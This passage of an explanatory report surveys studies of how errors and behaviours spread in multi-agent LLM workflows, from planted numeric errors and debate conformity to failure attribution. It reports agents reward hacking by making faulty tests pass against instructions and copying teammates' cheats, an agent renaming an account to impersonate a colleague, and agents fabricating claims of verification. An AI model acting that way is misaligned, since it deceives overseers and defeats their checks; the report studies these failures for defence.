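Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes by rewriting the history. They replaced the model's earlier answers with a set in which they controlled the share of wrong answers, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, the models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Some much larger models, with more than 200 billion parameters,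 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but also got worse when it contained mistakes. A likely explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more probable.

Reasoning models may avoid self-conditioning. The Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their traces did not refer back to those answers, which could be why. A firm shouldn't assume that its agents self-condition because older models did, or that they are immune, since the test was adding numbers, which is much simpler than what most agents do. Sinha and colleagues also read through failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks. They found something similar to self-conditioning in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (research questions), 33%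 on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They judged these failures by hand, and in such runs it is hard to tell a repeated mistake from a bad plan.

Removing older turns from the history helped considerably. It works in this task because the model needs only the latest total, which is rarely true in other tasks. A handoff similarly keeps the Researcher's false starts from the Analyst, but it also leaves out the footnote about restated revenue. Asking the models to recheck their totals worked less well. Some Gemma models improved at first, then ran out of context because the rechecking produced so much text. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

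### Planting 346 wrong numbers

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tracked how errors pass between agents. Their workflow has the same four agents as the investment firm's, in the same order, and its Reviewer also works without the filings. They gave it 140 questions from FinanceBench, a collection of questions about real company filings with known answers. After the Researcher had extracted its figures, a program changed two or three of them per question, 346 in total. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15–40%, and percentages by 3–12 percentage points. The Analyst, Writer and Reviewer then worked as usual.

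One of their examples shows how such an error changes form. The Researcher's notes give Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of the correct $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% rise. The Writer describes "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply-chain disruptions, and the Reviewer approves the text as well reasoned. Fixing the error then means correcting the percentage, the trend and the stated cause as well as the original figure.

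Singh and Pawar first measured how easily two detectors could find the planted errors at each stage. The first was GPT-4o, which judged whether the figures were plausible but had no access to the filings. The second was a program that compared the numbers with the correct answers, the supporting passages and the Researcher's original output.

| Output checked | GPT-4o without the filing | Program with reference values | Either one |
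|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest fall came at the first handoff, where the Analyst turned raw figures into ratios and growth rates. A raw figure can be checked against one line of a filing, but checking a growth rate means redoing the calculation. The Reviewer made almost no difference. In the final reports, 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) were missed by both detectors.

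That last figure is difficult to interpret because every percentage in the table is a share of all 346 errors, including any that were no longer in the text to be detected. In a later run without checks, only 65.9% of the wrong numbers were still present after the Writer had finished. Part of the fall in detection may therefore come from errors disappearing rather than becoming better hidden. Looking for the wrong number can also understate the harm, because a report could omit the misread 440 and still tell the client that revenue grew by 4.5%.

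Better models did better on the plausibility check but still missed errors. Among five models that checked the Researcher's output without the filing, detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. Several models found nearly all the altered percentages, which often looked absurd. Altered dollar amounts were harder to detect, because costs that are 13% too high are still believable for a company like Boeing. A more capable model may be better at recognizing figures that are unusual for an industry, but it can't verify a plausible figure without the filing.

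In the main experiment, Singh and Pawar ran three versions of the workflow on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without checks, 60.7% of the wrong numbers remained in the final report, compared with 58.4% when there was a check after the Reviewer. The third version had gates at all three handoffs, which marked wrong numbers and specified what the next agent should use instead, and 16.2% remained. Of 140 reports per version, 26 were free of planted errors without checks, 28 with the check after the Reviewer, and 96 with the gates.

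### Was it the timing?

Singh and Pawar's experiment compared gates that could correct errors with an end check that could only record them in finished reports. The end check therefore could not have reduced error survival, and the difference of 2.3 percentage points is presumably random variation. Singh and Pawar conclude that when you verify matters more than whether you verify, arguing that the gates and the end check used the same tool and so differed only in timing. But they did not test an end check that sends a faulty report back to the Writer.

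The quality scores indicate how large the random variation can be. An AI evaluator rated the reports at 4.16 out of 5 without checks, 4.44 with the end check and 3.93 with the gates. Singh and Pawar attribute the drop from 4.44 to 3.93 to the gates. But the end check did not change any text, and reports with it still scored 0.28 higher than unchecked reports, a larger difference than the 0.23 by which gated reports scored lower. The evaluator also had no access to the correct figures, and Singh and Pawar acknowledge that it could therefore rate a fluent report with a false number above a correct report with a gap.

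A second problem is that the gates compared each number with reference values, which a firm would not have. They accepted differences of up to 2% and almost never rejected a correct number (1 of 266 interventions). A firm's gate would first have to find the right figure in the filing, which is the step the Researcher got wrong. The planted errors were also easier to catch than many real mistakes would be. They were random changes of at least 15% to dollar amounts, while the Researcher's 440 is only 10% above the true 400. The 440 may well appear in another column of the same table, in which case a gate that only checked whether the number was in the filing would accept it.

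The mathematical model in the paper has a different weakness. Singh and Pawar describe the error as a Markov process, in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. They take the share of errors that each gate missed (24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%) and multiply:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The model predicts that 10.6% of the errors survive, but Singh and Pawar measured 16.2%. They attribute the gap to rounding and changes of format that the gates couldn't match. A more basic reason to distrust the prediction is that they calculated all three rates from the full 346. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the second describes errors that got past the first gate and the third describes errors that got past the first two.

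The gates' actual results overlapped heavily. The first gate flagged 75.4% of the errors, and all three together flagged 76.9%. Of roughly 85 errors that escaped the first gate, the other two caught about 5. If the rates could be multiplied, they would have caught nearly 50. All three gates ran the same program, so an error that one of them couldn't recognise, perhaps because of how the Researcher had written the number, usually got past the others as well. (AI graders can share blind spots too, which matters when several of them vote.)

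The 89.3% miss rate also makes the last gate look worse than it was. By the time it ran, only 24.6% of the original 346 wrong numbers were still in the text. It flagged 10.7% of the 346, or about 43% of those remaining. The same calculation gives about 78% for the first gate and 74% for the second. So wrong numbers became harder to recognise once the Writer had put them into prose, but the change was much smaller than the published rates suggest.

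Singh and Pawar advise firms to pay for the first gate before any other, since it found nearly all the errors that any gate found. This is sensible but not proven. After the first gate, 70.2% of the wrong numbers were still in the Analyst's output, compared with 92.2% in the unchecked workflow. The larger fall, to 24.6%, came after the second gate. Perhaps the Analyst often ignored the correction and the second gate had to repeat it. Or perhaps the Analyst passed on the wrong number with a note that it was wrong, and the Writer then used the right one. Running the workflow with only the first gate would settle this.

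The most reliable result is the difference between no checks and the gates, 60.7% against 16.2%, which doesn't depend on the end check or the Markov model. A check that has the correct figures and can change what the next agent receives removes most planted errors of this size. Flagging an error doesn't seem to ensure that it gets corrected, however. The gates flagged 76.9% of the errors, but the workflow fully corrected only 54.0%. In 87 of the 266 flagged cases, the wrong number was removed but never replaced with the right one. The size of the benefit from a gate without reference answers remains unknown, as does the value of an end check that can return a report. Handing over figures in fixed fields with their sources attached might prevent some of these errors, but Singh and Pawar didn't test that either.

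### What "17-fold amplification" means

Errors take different routes in other layouts. Kim and colleagues, a team from Google and MIT, compared 260 configurations of single agents and multi-agent systems. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, though one model was no longer available for two of the sets. They ran each model alone, as independent agents, with an orchestrator, as peers, and in the hybrid layout, keeping the tools, instructions and overall token budgets equal. None of these layouts is a sequential chain like the investment firm's, so the results apply to that chain only indirectly.

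On average, adding agents did not help much. Single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks, peers on 47.7%, orchestrated teams on 46.3%, hybrid teams on 45.2% and independent agents on 37.0%. Results varied widely by task. In financial analysis, orchestrated teams reached 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for single agents, because agents could look into filings, news and operations at the same time. In a Minecraft crafting task, where each move depends on the one before, single agents reached 56.8% and orchestrated teams 28.2%. Some teams assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

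The paper also reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold, while an orchestrator limits this to 4.4-fold. These figures cannot be multiples of the number of wrong answers. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, so no system could fail even twice as often.

Kim and colleagues define two kinds of amplification. The task-level factor, which concerns wrong answers, is the multi-agent system's failure rate divided by the single agent's. They put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates above give 63.0 ÷ 53.4, or about 1.18, for independent agents and almost exactly 1 for orchestrated teams.

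The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, which estimate how much extra computation results from failures of coordination between agents, based on the tokens in the execution traces. Even as a measure of wasted work, 17.2 is puzzling. It is the highest factor of any layout, yet independent agents don't exchange messages, and when Kim and colleagues classified the errors, they found a coordination-failure rate of 0% for this layout. They also used a single constant for each layout across all six sets of tasks, and in their statistical model the factor did not significantly predict success once they had accounted for the other measures of coordination (p = 0.658).

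The same paper has better evidence that agents can catch each other's errors. When an orchestrator or peers examined the work, there were on average 22.7% fewer factual errors than with single agents, while independent agents made 4.6% more than single agents. Fewer factual errors did not reliably lead to more completed tasks, possibly because messages between agents used up budget needed for the work itself. An orchestrated team took about 28 turns to do what a single agent did in about 7.

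### Chains that reduce errors

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) measured whether errors shrink as well as grow when agents work in sequence. The researchers ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. They split every answer into individual claims and scored each claim's support from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), using a comparison with reference facts and a language model's judgement.

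If h₁ is the average score of the first answer and h_L that of the last, their amplification factor is

A = h_L / h₁

A factor A below 1 means the chain has reduced the problem. In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, so A is about 0.64. Of the individual claims followed from one answer to the next, agents corrected 35.2% and weakened another 19.4%, while only 7.3% became worse. Another 21.3% remained unsupported, and most of the rest were deleted.

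The lower score may not mean that errors shrank as they passed along the chain. Factual accuracy, measured separately, also fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%. If the chains had mainly replaced false claims with true ones, accuracy should have risen. An agent can lower the score by deleting a claim or making it vaguer, and neither makes the answer more informative. Some agents also removed or distorted correct claims. A single agent reached 79.2% accuracy, so adding agents did not improve accuracy.

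The order of the models may explain another part of the improvement. In the main runs, GPT-5.3 seems always to have gone first and Llama 3 70B last, since Llama's average score matches the average for the third position to six decimal places. Llama also had the lowest score of the three models, so the chain would probably have improved at the end even if Llama had ignored the earlier answers. Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order in a separate comparison. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it went first, but 0.326 and 0.338 in the two orders where it went last. Working from earlier answers therefore seems to have lowered its score, though by less than the headline result implies.

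The two experiments are probably compatible. Most models learn a good deal about photosynthesis in training, so a later agent could recognise a false claim without being given a source. In Singh and Pawar's workflow, the Analyst had only the Researcher's figure for what Boeing had spent in a particular year. Errors should shrink more often when a later agent can check the claim independently, which for the investment firm would mean giving the Analyst the relevant page of the filing. That assumes the Analyst would rely on the page rather than the Researcher, and agents sometimes defer to one another even when they have better information.

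Figures like these may not be comparable because they can measure different things. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) plants an error in the first agent and tracks the share of agents that have adopted it after each message. In a chain, this share rises in steps as the error moves along. It measures how far the error has spread but not how much it damages the final answer. Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, defines a cascade as an error that persists or grows from stage to stage, which excludes errors that shrink.

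Mishra also estimates the chance of propagation from how often an error at one stage is followed by an error at the next, but concedes that this doesn't prove the first error caused the second. For example, a badly scanned filing could mislead the Researcher and, separately, an Analyst who looks at the same page. Planting errors avoids much of this problem, because the experimenter knows where each one started and can compare the same run with and without it.

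### Estimating the risk in a particular run

The firm can't use averages over hundreds of runs to determine whether today's report is wrong. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) proposes IE-Prop, a method that estimates the risk for each agent in a completed run. IE-Prop allows for an agent that spots an earlier mistake and for one that replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, whereas earlier methods mostly assumed that a doubtful message can only make the next agent's answer more doubtful.

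The method starts with a score b for the receiving agent, based on signs of uncertainty in its own output, such as how confident it said it was. A small trained network then reads what the sender wrote and how the receiver responded, and produces two adjustments. One, δ₀, applies if the sender was right, and the other, δ₁, applies if the sender was wrong. Nobody knows which is the case, so the method weights them by the sender's estimated risk r:

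δ = (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁

The receiver's risk is σ(b + δ), where the logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. If several agents sent messages, the method adds up their adjustments.

For example, the Analyst's own output might give b = −1.4, a risk of about 20%, while the Researcher's estimated risk is 30%. If the Analyst copied the figure without comment, the network might return δ₀ = −0.5 and δ₁ = 3. The weighted adjustment is then 0.55, and the Analyst's risk rises to about 30%. If the Analyst had questioned the figure and looked it up again, δ₁ might be only 0.2. The adjustment would then be −0.29, and the risk would fall to about 16%. The method then uses the Analyst's risk as r when it assesses the Writer, and so on down the chain.

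Ganguly and colleagues tested IE-Prop on four-agent systems answering questions in maths, medicine and general knowledge. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen right one, where guessing would score 0.5. IE-Prop beat an established method by about 0.05 on average but did worse in some settings. In sequential chains, passing the accumulated risk from agent to agent raised the average from 0.631 to 0.655. The gain was consistent, but at 0.655 the method still gives a wrong answer a lower risk estimate than a right one about a third of the time.

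Training the network also requires runs in which each agent's answer has already been marked right or wrong. The network needs the receiver's output before it can estimate anything, so it can't prevent a bad handoff. Ganguly and colleagues used only Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters, and describe the two adjustments as predictive associations, not proof of what caused an error.

A firm that is still choosing between workflows wants to know which design is more vulnerable to errors before it runs thousands of reports. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure how individual agents respond to errors in their input and use those responses to predict how errors will affect the whole system. Across six workflows, their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results (1 would be a perfect ranking), compared with 0.47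 for a regression that predicted the results directly. For the investment firm, this suggests testing the Analyst on its own with some deliberately wrong figures, and seeing how many it questions, before connecting it to the Writer.

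## How agents sway one another

A workflow can go wrong even when every figure is passed on unchanged, because an agent that reads another agent's conclusion may adopt it. Suppose the investment firm replaces its one Analyst with five, gives each the whole filing, and has them discuss the growth figure before reporting it, a setup called multi-agent debate. The Analysts no longer depend on the Researcher's notes, but each one's answer may now depend on what the others say.

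### One round of debate

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the usual debate procedure. Each agent first answers alone. The harness then shows every agent the others' responses and prompts it to answer again. After one or more of these rounds, a program counts the answers and returns the most common one.

Suppose three of the Analysts answer 15% and two misread the column and answer 4.5%. A majority vote at this point would give the correct figure of 15%. During the exchange, one of the two mistaken Analysts writes confidently that last year's revenue was $440 million, and two of the correct ones change their answers. The last correct Analyst, now outnumbered four to one, gives way in the next round, and the firm receives a unanimous wrong figure.

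Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for whether a round like this helps. Let p be the share of agents that are right, g the chance that a wrong agent becomes right, and h the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. One round changes the expected share by

(1 − p)g − ph

which is negative whenever p is above g/(g + h). If g is 0.2 and h is 0.4, the threshold is one third. A team that starts with three right answers out of five can then expect 2.2 after one round, and the chance that most of its agents are still right is only about 38%. Even if g and h are equal, a round lowers the accuracy of any team that is right more than half the time, because more of its agents have a correct answer to lose. The formula treats g and h as constant, whereas real agents respond to how many others disagree with them.

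### What voting adds and what discussion adds

Early studies often compared a debating team with a single run of one model. The team usually won, but it had also produced several answers and taken a vote. Choi and colleagues separated the two effects by voting on the agents' first answers, before any discussion. They used teams of five identical agents on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine and formal logic. In the version where every agent sees all the others, average accuracy was:

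| Model | One agent | Vote on first answers | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Averaged over both models, two rounds of debate beat a single agent by 4.5 percentage points. Voting without debate beat it by 7.6 points, so debate lowered accuracy by about 3 points. The most extreme case was Qwen on arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time on first answers but 67% of the time after three rounds of debate. Both models are small. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the best debates roughly tied with voting on the two benchmarks tested.

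Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found the same problem in an audit of nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system had beaten a single run. In 53 of these, it no longer did better once the single model could also answer several times.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model in which an agent treats each answer it reads as one more vote. Suppose an agent's belief is 6 parts for the right answer and 4 parts for the wrong one. It reads five answers, each with a 60% chance of being right, so on average it adds 3 parts to the right answer and 2 to the wrong one. Its belief is now 9 to 6, which is still 60%. Beliefs in any one debate may move either way, but their expected value stays the same (a process called a martingale). In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents also stayed roughly flat from round to round.

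The vote probably gets worse while individual accuracy stays flat because the agents' answers stop being independent. With two options and five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time. If discussion makes all five agree, the vote is right only as often as one agent, 60%, so the team loses 8 percentage points even though no agent has become less accurate on average.

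The model assumes that agents count answers and don't judge them. When Choi and colleagues locked in every correct answer as soon as an agent produced it, which requires the answer key, Qwen's accuracy in debate rose above 82%. Two practical substitutes that steered agents towards the previous round's majority reached about 76%, above ordinary debate but slightly below the plain vote.

### Are agents easier to mislead than to correct?

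*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) counted the answers agents changed during debates and found more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A raw count like this can mislead because a team that is mostly right has more right answers to change.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured separately how often models abandon correct answers and how often they correct wrong ones after hearing from peers. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then saw short messages from six simulated peers and answered again. In the baseline, three peers chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one. Models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers. When all six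 were right, models corrected 51.5% of their wrong ones.

Qu and colleagues conclude that misleading a model is much easier than correcting it, because the rate at which models were misled rose by 47 points and the rate at which they were corrected rose by 19. But the baseline already favoured the right answer, so switching to six wrong peers was a bigger change than switching to six right ones. It may be fairer to compare the rates reached with six unanimous peers, 62.9% misled and 51.5% corrected, which are much closer. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that even this gap could exist because the questions a model first got wrong were harder. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, followed a unanimous group more than 95% of the time, whether the group was right or wrong. For a firm, this is as worrying as a bias towards error.

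Giving one peer a title such as "team leader" raised harmful changes in the baseline from 15.6% to 20.6% and slightly reduced helpful ones. Telling models to think step by step cut harmful changes from 63.9% to 36.5% when peers were unanimously wrong, but it also made models less likely to accept a correction. Asking them to reflect and revise had a similar effect.

Larger models seem less likely to conform to their peers. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed 7.1% of the time when no peer supported their answer, compared with 27.8% for models of up to 4 billion. Some apparent conformity is just instability. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examined 2,436 cases in which an agent changed its answer after seeing only its peers' positions. In 55% of them, the agent also changed its answer when asked to reconsider alone. Measuring how much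 agents sway each other therefore requires a control in which they reconsider alone.

### When discussion helps

Discussion helps most when each agent knows something the others don't. For example, if one Analyst has the income statement and another has the footnote about restated revenue, they can combine the two by talking but not by voting. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if all agents have the same information, conversation between them can't add any. It might still help them think, but so would more samples or a longer reasoning trace.

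In what psychologists call a hidden profile task, the facts known to every member point to the wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by pooling what its members know individually. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) tested 15 models on such tasks and found that discussion improved on the agents' first answers, although the agents did not reliably bring up what only they knew.

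Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports how much accuracy is lost when facts are split among agents. Groups of four agents chose between two options, in 400 episodes per model. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so 17–36% of the time, worse than a coin toss, because the facts all four agents had favoured the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts scored close to 100%. So a firm that can fit the whole filing into one agent's context should do that before organising a discussion.

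Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when a correct minority can win over a mistaken majority. They recorded what each agent told the group and also asked it for its answer in private. Their condition uses these rates:

- c, how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway
- a, how often its private answer then matches the majority's as well
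- γ, how much more often agents that meet disagreement switch from wrong to right than from right to wrong

The minority can grow only if c is below

c* = γ / (γ + a)

For example, when γ is 0.2 and a is 0.3, c* is 0.4, so discussion can rescue the team only if agents hide their disagreement less than 40% of the time. Across nine models, the gain from discussion shrank as c rose relative to c* on three of the four sets of tasks, and the result on the fourth was unclear.

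Telling agents that honest dissent is valuable reduced withholding, but it isn't always enough. Forcing agents always to state their own view helped only one of four models, because the other three already said in public what they answered in private. Switching off reasoning helped more consistently. Models that reasoned were more likely to adopt the majority's answer privately, and they mostly shared evidence that supported their own choice.

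Mixing models can also help. *ARMOR-MAD* (2026) let three different models debate only when their first answers disagreed, and did better on all four benchmarks than the same models debating for a fixed number of rounds. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), which analysed 1,754 debates among three agents, the majority was right 74.3% of the time, and the outvoted agent was right in a further 10% of debates. To recover those cases, a system has to judge the answers on their merits. *When Debate Helps* (2026) lists this as one of two conditions for debate to beat a vote. The other is that some agent proposes the right answer.

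### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents can also pick up each other's methods, including forbidden ones. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models, though about 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass the test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

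Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

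Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of that gap could come from the problems themselves, since a problem that tempts one agent will probably tempt the next. Vaid controlled for this by planting cheats in the record. Among agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 44% cheated without a planted cheat and 96% with one accepted cheat in view. The share rose from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1, while GPT-5.6 Terra started at 17% and reached 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

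Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. When the record added that an audit had overturned the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) cheated too. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission, and they often cited it in their reasoning. But even a cheat labelled as rejected gives them a working example of how to pass a test that no honest solution passes. Vaid did not test deleting rejected cheats from the record.

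The habit of cheating partly carried over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, against 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. The share of the other agents that cheated reached 30% by the end when the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the planted-record experiments because, apart from the planted cheater, cheating neighbours were not randomly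 assigned. The spread also depended on the task, as none of the 3,055 agents cheated in the networks that worked on a second problem.

Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. After one warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that cheating also passes through shared memory and written plans. They trained small models until the models cheated, then gave other models the resulting code as reference. With ten such examples, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in under 1%. Vaid found a newer Claude model the most resistant, so a firm shouldn't assume that all of a developer's models are safe because one is resistant. GPT-5.5 cheated more when it received error messages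 and could try again, doing so in about a quarter of the tasks it had first failed.

Hu and colleagues derive a factor for whether cheating grows when it is still rare:

R = kθ / u

Here k is the number of examples each agent sees, θ is the chance that it cheats when exactly one of those examples is a cheat, and u is its success rate when none are. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, cheating declines if agents solve 80% of tasks honestly (R ≈ 0.6) and spreads if they solve 30% (R ≈ 1.7). Hard tasks are riskier because there are fewer honest solutions to copy.

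All of this evidence comes from programming. Something similar might happen at the investment firm if its gate accepts any figure with a page number, one Analyst invents a page number to pass it, and the others can see that it worked. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case outside the laboratory in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread through a shared message board. The agents may have found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced each other.

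### Recording the first answers

Agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than the same agreement before it. Suppose the answer is either 15% or 4.5%, each equally likely at the start, and each of the five Analysts is right 80% of the time. If all five arrive at 15% independently, the odds in its favour are 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. If one arrives at it and the other four copy, the odds are only 4 to 1, but the final report looks the same.

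First answers aren't fully independent either when the agents run on the same model. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a code branch the same name without being told to. Agents this similar are likely to misread the same column, so their effective number of votes may be far below five.

The harness should therefore save each agent's first answer, and the page it relies on, before showing the agent any other answers. It should also log what each agent had read when it changed its answer. A reviewer can then distinguish an Analyst that switched because of a footnote from one that switched because it was outnumbered. The agents' final statements may not show the difference. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that agents that had given in to a majority often still represented the premise of their original answer internally.

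Agents should also be able to see their own first answers. *Silent Dissent* reports that hiding these answers made one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, give in to the majority on 89% of questions, up from 8%. Compaction could cause the same effect by accident if it drops an agent's first answer from the history.

If the firm keeps the agents' first answers, it can count the vote from before the discussion and compare it with the result afterwards. It can also send any split vote to someone who will check the filing. In the example, the vote split three to two because the agents disagreed about whether last year's revenue was $400 million or $440 million.

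## Finding where a failed run went wrong

Suppose a client points out that the company's revenue grew by 15%, not 4.5%, and the investment firm has to find out what happened. The Writer included the wrong figure and the Reviewer approved it, but the mistake came from the Researcher, or even from the tool that turns filings into text.

An ordinary program often stops with an error message close to the faulty line, but an agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. The consequences of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to trace such failures by hand once runs are long and the agents depend heavily on one another.

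Wang and colleagues describe a run with an especially misleading symptom. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was, copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Someone who read only the end of the log would see an agent that waited too long, and might add a time limit. That would end the wait, but the agent would still have renamed an account without permission, and Turner would still not have received the question.

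### Labels for symptoms

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, a widely used set of labels for failures. It has 14 failure modes in three groups and comes with more than 1,600 labelled trajectories from seven multi-agent frameworks.

The system design issues group includes ignoring the task specification, repeating steps and not knowing when to stop. For example, ChatDev, a team of software-writing agents, used a fixed list of words when the task was to write the word game Wordle. Inter-agent misalignment covers breakdowns between agents. In one case, an agent withheld information about the username that another agent needed for a phone login. The task verification group covers missing or faulty checks. In one case, a chess program passed superficial checks even though it didn't work properly.

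Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88, which indicates very close agreement, among three people who labelled only 15 trajectories. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the large collection of 1,600 runs, so the reported frequency of each failure mode in that collection depends mostly on o1's labels. The kappa between o1's labels and human labels was 0.77.

The labels can help developers improve a system. Two design changes that Cemri and colleagues tried raised success by 9.4% and 15.6%. But a label doesn't establish what caused a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, note that Cemri and colleagues often found verification failures in successful runs too.

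Counting labels across many runs doesn't solve this problem. In a collection of attacks on AI agents, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of the successful attacks had reached the agent through responses from online services. But about 85% of the test tasks delivered their attacks that way, so the figure doesn't show that those responses are the weak point. Similarly, if the Researcher takes 85% of the steps in the firm's workflow, it will probably appear in most failure reports even if its steps are no more error-prone than the Analyst's.

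The same label can also cover different causes. Wang and colleagues applied "incorrect verification" to 44 of the 95 failed runs they studied. In each run, a verifier had approved something wrong, but the original faults were 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 corrupted handoffs, 4 misread observations and 2 defective task descriptions. Depending on the run, a better verifier would have needed to check the source of a claimed fact, the actual state of a website or file, or whether the team was answering the user's question.

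### Ninety-five failures from start to finish

Of those 95 runs, seven were MAST trajectories with human labels. The other 88 came from Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). Who&When has 126 short runs by teams that an algorithm assembled for each question, and 58 longer runs by Magentic-One, a hand-designed team with an orchestrator, a web surfer and other specialists. Human experts marked the agent and step responsible for each failure.

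For each of the 95 runs, a separate instance of Claude read the whole log and filled in a form with 38 fields. The fields covered where the fault entered, how it spread, whether anything in the log contradicted it, how the agents responded, and which controls might have caught it.

In the Who&When runs, faults usually entered early. The median entry point was 18% of the way through, which would be around the second step of a typical short run (9 steps) and the sixth of a typical long one (33 steps). The symptom usually appeared later, after about another two thirds of the run's length.

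The most common faults, at 42%, were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications. Some agents claimed to have looked up or verified something when they hadn't, and others gave a tool a placeholder such as "path_to_local_copy" instead of a real location, and the tool then reported success. Misread or ignored observations, like the firm's 440, made up 11%. A median of 8.5 steps passed before their effects were visible, compared with 5 for fabrications. In 10 runs, the manager gave its team a garbled or different question, so the agents that answered never received the real one.

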